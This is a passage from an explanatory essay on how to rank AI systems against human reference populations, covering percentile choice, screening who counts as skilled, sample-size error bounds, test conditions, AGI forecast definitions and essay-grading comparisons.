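That is a good reply to the complaint that percentiles change when the population does, but it is still necessary to say who the people were. A reader who sees "16 hours" needs to know that it means a contractor's hours.

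A fixed standard can also shift when testers revise it. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 systems' horizons in January after changing its tasks and software. The new figures generally fell within the old margins of error, so the change did little harm, but comparing an old figure with a new one would have mixed two slightly different scales.

### When to use a standard and when to use a rank

Whether a system is safe to use depends mainly on whether it meets a standard. If a hospital can't accept more than one missed fracture in 100, a system that misses four isn't good enough, even if most radiologists miss five. The same goes for dangerous abilities. A developer deciding whether a system needs stronger safeguards should care more about whether it can carry out a serious cyberattack than about how many people could do the same.

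The standard has to include the reliability that the job requires. On the curve used earlier, a system that succeeds 50 percent of the time on tasks that take people 16 hours would succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks that take people less than about five minutes. This is a rough extrapolation, since METR says that measuring 99 percent reliability accurately would take many more tasks, but it shows that a 50 percent success rate is weak evidence of safety.

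An employer choosing between a system and human translators needs a rank, or at least the translators' results on the same work. An employer who knows only that the system makes two mistakes a page can't tell whether the translators would make one or ten. Economists who want to know which workers a system could replace need the same kind of comparison.

Some decisions need both a fixed standard and a comparison with people. If a hospital can't find enough radiologists, its emergency doctors may have to read the X-rays. If those doctors miss eight fractures in 100, a system that misses four could make patients safer despite failing the hospital's standard. The useful comparison is then with the emergency doctors, and the system's percentile among radiologists doesn't matter.

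## Deciding who has the skill

A hospital that compares an AI system with its own emergency doctors can list them by name. A claim about "skilled adults" in general has no such list, so the tester has to decide who has the skill. This is fairly easy for English writing, the example Morris and colleagues gave, but harder for photo editing. Millions of people brighten their holiday pictures, a smaller number do elaborate work as a hobby, and a few edit photos for a living. Skill increases gradually across these groups, so the tester has to choose where the reference population begins.

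### How adding amateurs raises a percentile

Suppose an AI system and 1,000 professional photo editors take the same test, and the system beats 400 of the editors. That puts it at the 40th percentile, below the 50th percentile that *Levels of AGI* requires for "Competent". The tester then adds 1,000 amateurs, and the system beats 900 of them. It has now beaten 1,300 of 2,000 people, or 65 percent, so it passes the threshold without having improved.

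The tester didn't need nearly that many amateurs. With n of them, the system's percentile is

100 × (400 + 0.9n) / (1,000 + n)

which reaches 50 when n is 250. Here is the same system in five reference populations:

| Reference population | People beaten | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| The better half of the professionals | 0 of 500 | 0 |
| All the professionals | 400 of 1,000 | 40th |
| Professionals and 250 amateurs | 625 of 1,250 | 50th |
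| Professionals and 1,000 amateurs | 1,300 of 2,000 | 65th |
| Amateurs only | 900 of 1,000 | 90th |

Adding more amateurs like these brings the percentile closer to 90 but never gets it there, so the system can't become "Expert" this way. If the added amateurs were weaker, and the system beat 95 percent of them, it would take 10,000 to make it "Expert".

Every percentile in the table is correct. A photo agency considering replacing its editors should use the 40th. But someone applying the rule in *Levels of AGI* could defend the 65th, because good amateurs have the skill, and the paper's English example doesn't require anyone to write for a living.

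### Four ways to draw the line

Testers can count people as skilled because they have a qualification, because they do the job, because they say they have the skill, or because they pass a separate test. All four methods make mistakes. Here is how each could go wrong for translating Japanese into English:

| Who counts as skilled | Wrongly admits | Wrongly excludes |
|---|---|---|
| People with a licence or degree | a graduate in Japanese who hasn't used it for 20 years | someone who grew up speaking both languages |
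| People who do the job, often for a minimum time | someone who has translated badly for ten years | a gifted translator in her first year |
| People who say they can do it | a tourist who overrates his Japanese | a good translator who compares herself with better ones |
| People who pass a screening test | someone who guesses well | a good translator who has a bad day |

A licence is easy to check, and the tester can't adjust it to get a better result. Requiring one works best in fields like medicine, where practising without a licence is illegal and few practitioners lack one. Even there, a licence often covers much more than the task being tested. If a system that reads brain scans were ranked against all licensed doctors, the comparison group would include psychiatrists and dermatologists. In programming, requiring a degree would exclude people who taught themselves.

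Occupation is the natural criterion for questions about jobs. Counting a bad translator with ten years' experience is a mistake only if the tester wants to measure ability. An employer who wants to compare a system with the existing workforce should count everyone in it, including the people who aren't very good.

Self-reports are easy to collect, but the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes 421 people who made predictions about AI, of whom 73 percent claimed some professional or academic experience in the field. "Some experience" could mean a research career or a single university project. A specific question, such as whether someone can read a Japanese newspaper without a dictionary, is less ambiguous, but people can still exaggerate to get a paid place in a study.

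A screening test measures the skill most directly, but even a fairly accurate one can pass many unskilled people when the skill is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants can translate Japanese, and the test passes 90 percent of them and 10 percent of everyone else. Then 90 translators and 90 people who can't translate pass. A system that beats half of those translators and all of the others would be at the 75th percentile of people who passed, though it is at the 50th among the translators. If the test passed only 1 percent of the unskilled applicants, the system would be at about the 55th.

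A screening test still requires judgement, because the tester has to choose the pass mark. But readers can see from the questions what "skilled" means, which they can't do with a job title. A screening test seems the best of the four methods for claims about ability, but occupation is better for claims about replacing workers.

### Why not use scores on the main test?

Using the main test instead of a screening test to decide who is skilled is circular, because the same scores decide both who is in the group and how the system ranks within it. If only people who score at least 70 count as skilled, a system that scores 69 is at the 0th percentile by definition. The tester can raise its percentile by lowering the cutoff.

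This method also selects people for being lucky. Suppose 1,024 people who know nothing about a subject guess the answers to ten true-or-false questions. On average, 56 of them will get at least eight right. A tester who counts those 56 as skilled will put a system that gets seven right at the 0th percentile. If the 56 people guess again on a similar test and the system again gets seven right, it will beat about 83 percent of them on average.

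Luck plays a smaller part in most real tests, but people just above a cutoff will still tend to have scored better than they usually would. Using one set of questions to choose the people and a different set to rank them solves this problem. The human baseline in ARC-AGI-3 doesn't do this, because the baseline for each level comes only from people who finished that level, including any who found the solution by chance.

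Ranking GPT-4's bar exam score only among candidates who passed is also circular, but it is easier to justify because the pass mark matters outside the test. People generally have to reach it to become lawyers. Using licensed lawyers as the comparison group for a different task, such as drafting a contract, would not be circular.

### Experienced professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the comparisons with working professionals. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including accountants, lawyers and nurses. Each task consists of a request and a finished piece of work, such as a spreadsheet or a slide presentation, based on work a professional had actually done.

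The professionals had to have worked in their occupation for at least four years, and they averaged 14. They also needed a strong résumé that showed recognition, promotion and management responsibilities, and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. These requirements exclude most beginners and many people who are good at their jobs but have never managed anyone. They could also admit managers who are out of practice, though that is less of a worry because the tasks came from the professionals' own work.

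For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI systems' work with the professional's without being told which was which. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of the time. Two graders agreed in 71 percent of cases.

A win-or-tie rate compares the system with only one person's work on each task, so it is not quite a percentile. But if those people were a random sample of some population, the rate would estimate the system's average percentile in that population, counting ties as wins. So 47.6 percent puts Claude Opus 4.1 just below the median of people like the ones OpenAI recruited.

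The system's standing among everyone in those occupations was probably higher. If the recruits were typical of the better half of their occupations, and the system always beat the other half, it would be at about the 74th percentile overall. In their cost calculations, Patwardhan and colleagues value the experts' time at the median wage for each occupation, and they acknowledge that this is probably too low because they chose highly experienced people.

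The experts also had the advantage of working on problems they had brought themselves. METR found that people who maintain a piece of code can fix it much faster than skilled outsiders, and something similar may be true of accountants working on their own spreadsheets. Reviewers commented on each task several times, and the experts revised it between rounds, so the comments may have improved the human work too.

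A system can lose to such an expert and still do useful work. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, the most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but not as good as the human's. About 29 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Some of the acceptable work might have beaten a less experienced professional's, so requiring less experience could have turned some of these losses into wins.

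Claude Opus 4.1 is long out of date, and newer results from GDPval tasks are hard to compare with its 47.6 percent. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) still compares a model's work with one expert's, but uses an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, as the judge. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, adapted the tasks and reports results in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. It put GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, which by the usual formula means Astra would win about 44 percent of direct comparisons. That gap doesn't show how either model compares with a professional.

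### Specialists and people from other fields

Someone can be an expert on one question in a test and a beginner on the next. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, deals with this by comparing specialists in a question's field with skilled people from other fields. A chemist would be a specialist on the chemistry questions but not on the physics ones. Combining the two groups would raise a system's percentile, just as adding amateurs to the photo editors would, even though everyone might have a doctorate.

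On GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of these questions, specialists average about 70 percent, while Romero and colleagues report that leading AI models score 85 to 88 percent. The models beat the specialists' average, but that average doesn't show how many specialists they beat. If half of the specialists scored 90 percent and the other half 50, the average would be 70, and a model that scored 86 percent would beat only half of them.

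The Virology Capabilities Test uses a narrower definition of who has the skill. It covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments, knowledge that could help with both medical research and biological weapons. An expert on influenza may know little about plant viruses, so each expert answers questions in their own area, and the testers rank the experts individually.

A tester can calculate a percentile by comparing the system with each expert on the questions that expert answered. If an expert got 5 out of 20 right and the system got 8 of the same 20, the system beat that expert. The percentile is the share of experts the system beats. In the earlier example of a test on ten professions, comparing the system with each person only on that person's own profession would lower it from the 100th percentile to the 0th.

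Somebody still has to decide which questions belong to each expert's area. If the experts choose, they may avoid questions they find difficult, which would make the human scores too high. If the tester chooses, some experts will get questions from neighbouring areas, and their scores will be too low.

The format at least makes it hard to do well by guessing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of the test released in July 2026, with 279 questions of four to ten statements each. Test takers must pick out all the correct statements and no others. If any combination is possible, a random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right with four statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten. Beam's developers used only the 107 questions that don't need an image. To rank Beam against experts, they would need the experts' scores on those same questions.

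A related test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, also gives experts questions in their own areas. According to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, a score of 31 percent is higher than the median expert's. A model that scores 31 percent on the whole test may still be worse than the experts in some areas. For example, it might score 52 percent in one area and 10 percent in another of equal size. If the typical expert in each area scores 30 percent, the model beats the typical expert in the first area but scores far below the typical expert in the second, which matters if the second is more dangerous. Ranking the model against each expert on that expert's own questions would reveal the difference.

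### Which humans do AGI forecasts mean?

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also depend on which people an AI has to match. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires an AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks those professionals do. The AI must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

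Here, everyone who works in an occupation counts as having its skill, regardless of experience. That makes the 90th percentile somewhat easier to reach than it would be among GDPval's experts. If exactly the better half of an occupation met GDPval's requirements, the 90th percentile of the whole occupation would be the 80th percentile of that half. But the standard is much stricter than "Expert AGI" in *Levels of AGI*. For writing, it would compare the AI with professional writers, whereas *Levels of AGI* would compare it with everyone who is fluent in English. It also exempts no occupation, so an AI that outperformed the best people in every office job but one wouldn't count.

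The Institute ties the comparison to how well professionals performed in 2025. This sensibly stops the standard from rising if workers improve or falling if the best ones leave for other jobs.

The median AI expert on the Institute's panel gave an 80 percent chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that such an AI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, and superforecasters, who have strong prediction records, gave 2047. However, a footnote to the results describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. In an occupation with a million workers, 100,000 are above the 90th percentile, but only a few could claim to be the best. Anyone who had the footnote's standard in mind would have good reason to choose a later date.

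Metaculus, a website where people make forecasts, has a much easier standard for what it calls "weakly general AI". An earlier version of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, sets four tasks that it describes as easy for a "typical college-educated human". One is the mathematics section of the SAT, an exam for university applicants, on which the AI must reach the 75th percentile of that year's students. Only about a quarter of the students score that high. College graduates would probably do better than the average applicant, but it seems a stretch to say that the typical one would find it easy. The other tasks are a conversation test, a set of language puzzles and an old video game. In late October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was September 2027.

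Another Metaculus question, *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016), compares AI with graduate students. The Manifold prediction market question *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030* reproduces its rules. Three students from the top 25 research universities, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science, spend two hours answering the same exam questions as the AI. The examiners choose questions that favour the students. The students are much stronger than typical graduates, but each may have to answer questions outside their subject, unlike the experts in the virology test. In late 2025, forecasters gave a 96 percent chance of parity before 2040.

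The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) compared AI with a person in the top 5 percent who can consult experts. Judges question the person and the AI and try to tell which is which. Access to experts partly answers the objection that no individual can match specialists in every field, since someone who knows no chemistry can ask a chemist.

The choice of people explains only part of the gap of more than 20 years between 2027 and 2050. The two forecasts came from different groups, and the Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, months before the Metaculus figure. The Metaculus question also requires only four tasks. But the panel's other answers suggest that the standard matters a great deal. The panel's median date was 2030 for an AI that succeeds 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. So the panel expected AI to do a day's skilled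 programming fairly reliably about 20 years before it could outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every office job.

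## How many people to test, and under what conditions

A narrower reference population can make a percentile more relevant, but it usually means testing fewer people, which makes the percentile less precise. If only influenza specialists count as skilled, for example, testers have to recruit from a much smaller group than all doctors and pay more for each hour of testing.

### How far off a percentile can be

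If a system beats a share p of n randomly chosen people, the standard error of its percentile is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is the typical gap between the sample's estimate and the true value for the whole population. The estimate falls within one standard error of the true value about two times in three, and within two about 19 times in 20. If a system beats 50 of 100 people, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or five percentile points, so the system's true percentile could easily be anywhere from the 40th to the 60th.

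Here are the standard errors, in percentile points, for samples of different sizes:

| People tested | System at the 50th percentile | At the 90th | At the 99th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Halving the error takes four times as many people. Researchers who work on psychological tests worry about this error even in large samples. *Improving confidence intervals for normed test scores*, for example, studied it in samples of 501, 1,001 and 2,001 people.

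Choosing a relevant group usually matters more than measuring it precisely. Switching the comparison group from February's bar exam candidates to first-time takers lowered GPT-4's rank by about 28 percentile points. A random sample of only 100 first-time takers would have had a standard error of about 5 points, so it would almost certainly have given a better comparison with newly trained lawyers than the complete February results did.

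A very narrow population also has the advantage that a tester can reach much of it. If only 60 people in the world study a certain virus and a tester recruits 30 of them at random, only 30 scores remain unknown. The standard error at the median is then about 6.5 points, compared with 9.1 for 30 people drawn from a very large population.

### When the system beats everyone

The formula fails when a system beats everyone in the sample, because p is then 1 and the standard error is 0, even if the sample was three people. One alternative is the Agresti–Coull method, which *National Norms and Differential Item Functioning Tests of the Parent-Report MFQ* uses to put 95 percent ranges around the percentiles of children's scores on a questionnaire. For an AI system, the method in effect adds to the sample about two people who beat the system and two who lost to it before calculating the range.

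Another approach is to ask how many better people there could be without any of them turning up in the sample. Suppose a share π of experts would beat the system. The chance that none of n randomly chosen experts does so is (1 − π)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of π that makes this chance 5 percent:

π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004) derived this bound in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. They warned doctors not to conclude from such a trial that the drug is harmless. If no one in a small group of experts beats an AI system, it is just as risky to conclude that no expert can.

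| Experts tested, all beaten | Largest share who might beat the system | Claim this supports |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | above the median |
| 10 | 26% | above the 74th percentile |
| 30 | 9.5% | above the 90th percentile |
| 100 | 3.0% | above the 97th percentile |
| 299 | 1.0% | above the 99th percentile |

If a system beats all 30 experts tested, that result supports only the claim that it is above the 90th percentile. This is enough for "Expert" on the scale in *Levels of AGI*. The next level requires the 99th percentile, and showing that takes about ten times as many people.

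If one of the 30 experts beats the system, the upper bound rises from 9.5 percent to about 15 percent. With one defeat, a test would need 46 experts to support "above the 90th percentile" and 473 to support "above the 99th."

Good systems will often fail these tests. A system at the 95th percentile has only about a 23 percent chance of beating all 29 randomly chosen experts, the smallest sample that can support a claim to be above the 90th. To recognise such a system reliably, a tester needs a larger sample and a rule that allows some defeats.

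### Beating the best person tested

Some testers ask whether a system beats the best person in the sample. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell and colleagues call this a somewhat stronger test than reaching the 99th percentile, but say it is hard to quantify the uncertainty around a maximum. The standard also gets harder to meet as the sample grows. On average, the best of 10 randomly chosen people is at about the 91st percentile of the population, the best of 57 at the 98th, and the best of 1,000 at the 99.9th.

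Anthropic uses this kind of threshold in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. In one test, the model must predict how well RNA sequences will perform an unknown function and design better ones. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has given the test to 57 people since 2018, all from what Anthropic calls the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic set a lower threshold at the 75th percentile of these people's scores and a higher one at their top score.

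The model's prediction score was above the 90th percentile, and Anthropic concluded that it matched the top performers in the US labour market. But a comparison with 57 people gives only a rough percentile. A model that beat 52 of the 57 would be at the 91st percentile, with an Agresti–Coull interval from about the 81st to the 97th. Anthropic's conclusion is reasonable if "top performers" means the leading edge as a whole. If it means the few best people in the country, 57 people are too few to support it, because even a model that beat all of them might lose to 5 percent of the population they came from.

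### Volunteers are not a random sample

All these calculations assume that the tester chose people randomly and independently from the reference population. Experts who agree to take a test are rarely a random sample, and the best ones may be too busy to take part.

Suppose 10 percent of experts would beat a system. A random sample of 30 experts would include none of them about 4 percent of the time. If those top experts are half as likely as the others to take part, the chance of getting none rises to about 20 percent. A tester who got none and assumed the sample was random would report "above the 90th percentile" with 95 percent confidence, when the true confidence would be about 80 percent.

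People recruited from the same laboratory or circle of friends may also resemble one another, so 30 of them provide less information than 30 strangers. *Think Fast* (2026), which measures how long a task AI models can do without writing out their reasoning, recruited people from its authors' professional networks. They made 733 attempts at problems, but there are only 31 participation records, and several may belong to the same person. This matters less when people are used to time tasks, as they were here. For a percentile, the sample size would be the number of people, not the number of attempts.

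### The system's score varies too

A large sample doesn't help if the system's own score is unreliable. In *UK population norms for the modified dental anxiety scale with percentile calculator*, the range around a patient's percentile covers only the error from testing a sample of the population, not the chance that the same patient would answer differently on another day.

AI models also give different answers when testers repeat a question, and small changes to a test can reverse a ranking. When Anthropic updated the software for its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, described earlier, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59 to 55 percent and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56 to 59. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, but anyone who ranks models against people should repeat the test often enough to know how much scores vary.

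### What developers should disclose

Readers need to know about the people tested to judge any of this. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of whether AI could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and elsewhere. For each requirement, they give a minimum, a fuller version and an invented example:

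| Subject | Minimum | Fuller version | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | number and qualifications | how the tester recruited them, including likely biases | 15 people with relevant PhDs, 13 of them based in the US |
| Scores | average or similar figure | uncertainty, and any differences from the AI's test | average of 62%, with a 95% range of 51.7% to 72.3% |
| Conditions | time allowed and resources available | incentives, time actually spent and any problems | 8 hours, internet but no AI tools, $200 an hour plus bonuses |

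A developer that tests no people should explain why and offer another comparison, such as thresholds set by a panel of experts.

McCaslin and colleagues base much of this on a 2025 review of human baselines by Kevin Wei and colleagues. They cite several common faults that the review identifies. Samples are often too small, recruitment can favour certain kinds of people, and testers sometimes shorten the human version of a test to save money. Developers also claim that a model is "above human average" without saying how expert the humans were. For small samples, the review recommends calculating the necessary size in advance.

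These disclosures would be a big improvement, but they aren't enough for calculating a percentile. In the invented example, 51.7 to 72.3 percent is the uncertainty around the experts' average, not the range of their individual scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the experts would outscore a system that got 75 percent, even though its score is above that interval. Developers should therefore publish each participant's score (without names). The standard also covers only reporting, so a developer could follow it fully while testing too few people. Beating all 15 experts in the example would show only that a system was above the 81st percentile.

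In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to three AI company reports that predated it. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores for the six tests, the model beat the experts on three and perhaps matched them on the other three.

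Even that comparison had a flaw, which they acknowledged. On the virology test, the experts had to find every correct statement, while Gemini only had to choose one answer. The format matters a lot. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59 percent when they had to choose one answer, but 35 and 44 percent when they had to find every correct statement, though the questions also differed slightly. Experts averaged about 22 percent on the harder version, so comparing their score with o3's 59 percent would make its lead look like 37 points instead of 22.

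### Time, pay and effort

Test conditions affect how well people do, so they can change a model's percentile even when the tester chooses the right people. Ivanova (2024), in *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology*, recommends giving people and models the same conditions by default and explaining any differences. That is a good default, but identical conditions aren't always possible or fair. For example, people need breaks and a readable screen.

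Time is especially hard to equalise. In Anthropic's RNA test, people could spend up to two or three hours, while the models had two hours of tool use and a limit on how much text they could process. A model can write and run code much faster than a person, so it can do more work in the same time. The fairest limit depends on what the tester wants to know. A self-driving car must respond quickly, but a scientist designing a molecule may not mind waiting a day for an answer.

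Pay affects who takes part and how hard they try. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if participants don't try, the human scores will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is. In their invented example, the experts earn bonuses for high scores and rate their own effort afterwards.

Paying people for each task they solve can lower their measured success rate. People who helped test the puzzles in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) received a fixed payment plus $5 for each task they solved. They succeeded in 62 percent of 13,405 attempts, where an attempt meant looking at a task for more than five seconds. The bonus gave people a reason to skip hard puzzles and look for easier ones, and each skip after five seconds counted as a failure. The success rate is therefore probably lower than it would have been if everyone had kept trying.

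Losing discouraged participants has the opposite effect. Suppose a system beats 60 of 100 people, but the 20 weakest leave before finishing. It then beats 40 of the remaining 80 and falls from the 60th percentile to the 50th. *H-ARC* (2024), an online study of people solving the original ARC puzzles, cut the number of tasks per person from ten to five partway through to reduce dropout.

### Practice and extra attempts

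Practice can help both people and machines. The 407 participants in *ARC-AGI-2* attended 515 sessions, so about a fifth of the sessions were return visits by people who had already practised on similar puzzles. A system that had never seen such puzzles would be at a disadvantage against those people.

In its later games, the ARC Prize Foundation found that preparing an AI system had a much larger effect. It hired researchers to build supporting software around a few public games, then tried the software on others. With one program, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game and stayed at 0 on another. The foundation excludes specially prepared systems from its official scores because the people it tests have never seen the games.

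Exam candidates prepare, so a comparison with them should not exclude preparation. Even a more detailed prompt raised GPT-4's ranking by 23 percentile points on part of the bar exam.

People and the AI system also need to have the same number of attempts. *H-ARC* gave people three attempts at each puzzle and told them after each one whether they were right. Someone with a 50 percent chance of success on each attempt would solve 87.5 percent of such puzzles, even without learning anything from the feedback. Ranking a system's first attempts against those results would make its percentile too low.

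AI developers are more often tempted to do the opposite and give the model extra attempts, since running it again is cheap. If a system's results are distributed exactly like those of randomly chosen experts, it is at the 50th percentile. But if it makes eight attempts and the tester keeps only the best, it will beat a randomly chosen expert's single attempt eight times out of nine, which puts it at the 89th percentile. Anthropic avoided this problem in its RNA thresholds by using the average of eight attempts. It also reported that one attempt beat the top person, which is much weaker evidence.

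### Language and country

A test in English partly measures how well people read English. A Japanese engineer may know as much as an American one but run out of time because she reads English more slowly. Including many people like her would raise a system's percentile without showing that it was any better at engineering. If the claim is about engineering, the tester should let people work in their strongest language.

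The language of the test also matters. Ivanova notes that models' results in English may not reflect how well they do in other languages. She also warns that psychologists rely too heavily on participants from educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, and asks researchers to say which human population they mean. A system that scores above the 90th percentile of American doctors in English might not score above the 90th percentile of Brazilian doctors in Portuguese.

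### Should people be allowed to use AI?

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell and colleagues want people to have the same tools as the system, but they recognise that tools can change what a test measures. If both sides can search the internet, a history quiz tests searching more than memory.

Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people tested should have AI tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. They give the example of judging whether a self-driving car is safe enough. The alternative is usually a person driving a car with some automatic safety features, so a comparison with people driving without any would be less informative.

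The same reasoning applies to jobs. If accountants already use AI, an employer considering full automation should compare the system with accountants who use AI. A claim about whether machines have matched human abilities should rest on a comparison with people working without AI. Both reference populations are legitimate, but they can give very different percentiles.

If people can use the same system they are ranked against, anyone can tie with it by submitting its answer unchanged. The system can beat only people who make its answers worse, so its percentile mostly measures whether human involvement helps. That is useful for deciding whether to keep a person involved, but it is weak evidence of how capable the system is. The percentile will also change whenever people get a better assistant, so testers should report which AI tools people used and when.

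AI can also make it harder to tell people who have a skill from people who don't. Anthropic reports an exercise in which five biologists, each working with an expert on language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

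Five teams are too few for a firm conclusion, and no team worked without AI, so the exercise doesn't show how much difference AI made. But if AI does narrow the gap between specialists and other biologists, "people with the skill" will be a larger group when AI is available. A tester would have to decide whether that group includes people who can do the task only with AI.

### Secret use of AI

People may also use AI when the rules forbid it, especially if they work from home and earn bonuses for high scores. Suppose a system would beat 90 of 100 people working alone, but 30 of them, spread evenly across the range of ability, secretly copy its answers. It now beats 63 people and ties with 30. This puts it at the 63rd percentile if ties don't count as wins, the 78th if each counts as half a win, and the 93rd if each counts as a full win. If the 30 people use a better system instead, the original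 system is at the 63rd percentile however ties are counted.

Forbidding AI, as in the invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, works only if everyone is honest. Testing people under supervision, as the ARC Prize Foundation does at its centre in San Francisco, makes cheating harder but limits the sample to people who can get there. That is a serious drawback when the reference population is a few hundred specialists scattered around the world. A tester could compromise by supervising people over video, or by testing some in person and checking whether those tested at home do suspiciously better.

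## Rating AI on writing

Morris and colleagues rank AI's English writing against that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. That group includes people who never write anything longer than an email, engineers who learned English as adults, students who write an essay every week, and professional novelists. Many people in this group couldn't write a good essay.

### Fluency and skill

Writing a good English essay requires fluency in English, but many fluent people still can't write one. Writing well also takes practice at working out what to say, putting it in order and cutting what isn't needed.

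Many adults write very little. If nine in ten fluent adults rarely write anything longer than an email, a system that beats only those people is "Expert" on Morris and colleagues' scale, even though everyone who writes regularly writes better than it does. Limiting the comparison to people with the skill prevents this problem for Japanese translation but not for writing, because nearly every literate adult counts as having the skill.

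Fluent adults are a sensible comparison for everyday writing. People who need to complain to a landlord would otherwise write the letter themselves, so a system that writes better than most fluent adults is useful to most of them. A publisher, though, should compare the system with authors. "Fluent" also has no agreed cutoff, so two testers could follow the same rule and disagree about whether to include an engineer who works in English but writes much better in Portuguese.

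### GPT-4's English exams

In 2023, OpenAI reported percentiles for GPT-4 on three exams that include essays in English:

| Exam | Who takes it | GPT-4's grade | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP English Literature | secondary school students | 2 out of 5 | 8th to 22nd |
| AP English Language | secondary school students | 2 out of 5 | 14th to 44th |
| GRE Writing | mostly people applying to graduate school | 4 out of 6 | about 54th |

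These results are old now, but they were strikingly poor for a model that did so well on other exams. GPT-3.5 got the same three grades.

The AP grades also cover multiple-choice questions about reading. In Literature, GPT-4 got 73 percent of those right but earned only 39 percent of the available marks for its essays. OpenAI's check found all the essay questions in the training data, so unfamiliar questions probably weren't the reason. One or two contractors with experience marking such essays graded the answers.

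According to College Board's *2022 AP Score Distributions*, 14.5 percent of English Language students got a 1 and 29.8 percent got a 2, so a 2 runs from the 14th percentile to the 44th. The same grade now ranks lower. In College Board's *AP English Language and Composition Student Score Distributions* (2025), it runs from the 10th percentile to the 26th, because a much larger share of the 617,689 students than in 2022 got at least a 3. The figures don't show whether the students wrote better or the grading became more generous.

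The GRE writing percentile is sensitive to small differences in marking. ETS's *GRE General Test Interpretive Data* puts a score of 4, which GPT-4 received, at the 56th percentile of people who took the test between 2019 and 2022. A score of 3.5 is at the 38th and 4.5 is at the 81st, so one slightly harsher or more lenient grader could have moved GPT-4 by about 20 percentile points. About a quarter of candidates got exactly 4, and counting half of them as below GPT-4 would put it at about the 68th percentile.

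GPT-4 ranked higher among future graduate students than among schoolchildren, probably because the two exams set different kinds of essay. The version of the GRE that GPT-4 took asked candidates to argue about a general issue and to assess an argument, whereas AP English Literature asks them to analyse literature. The comparison group matters even within the GRE. ETS's *GRE General Test Interpretive Data by Graduate Major Field* splits candidates into about 300 intended fields so that applicants can compare themselves with others planning to study the same subject.

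In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models "Competent" at short essays, meaning at least as good as the median fluent adult. The GRE result supports that rating, since the median applicant to graduate school probably writes better essays than the median fluent adult. The AP results look worse for the rating but don't refute it, because students who have just spent a year practising essays may well write better ones than adults who haven't written any since school. None of these exams tested a sample of fluent adults, so the rating remains a plausible guess.

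### Turning preferences into a ranking

After choosing the right people, researchers still have to decide how to score their writing. Unlike the correctness of an arithmetic answer, the quality of an essay depends on a reader's judgement, as the grading of GPT-4's bar exam essays showed. Researchers often avoid marks by showing readers two texts, without saying who wrote them, and asking which is better.

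The Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into a ranking. It gives each writer a strength, s, and assumes that the chance of a reader preferring writer i's text to writer j's is

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

Suppose readers prefer Ana's stories to Ben's two times in three, and Ben's to Carla's two times in three. If Carla's strength is 1, Ben's is 2 and Ana's is 4. The model then predicts that readers will prefer Ana's stories to Carla's four times in five, even if no reader has compared the two.

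Suppose an AI system's stories beat Ben's 60 percent of the time. Its strength must be 3, because 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.6. It should then beat Carla 75 percent of the time and Ana 43 percent of the time. The system ranks above two of the three writers, so it is at the 67th percentile of this small group.

Real results never fit this neatly, so researchers use a computer to find the strengths that make the observed choices most likely. Only the ratios between strengths matter. (Elo ratings are the same idea on a logarithmic scale, where having twice the strength is worth about 120 points.)

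To place a system among 100 writers, a tester would collect several texts from each, since the quality of a person's writing varies, and have readers compare them. The tester would then use the comparisons to calculate a score for each writer and for the system, and count the writers who scored below the system.

The model assumes that a single number can describe how good each writer is. If experts prefer Ana and everyone else prefers Carla, their order depends on how many experts the tester recruited. Calculating a separate ranking for each kind of reader is better.

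### Why a win rate isn't a percentile of writers

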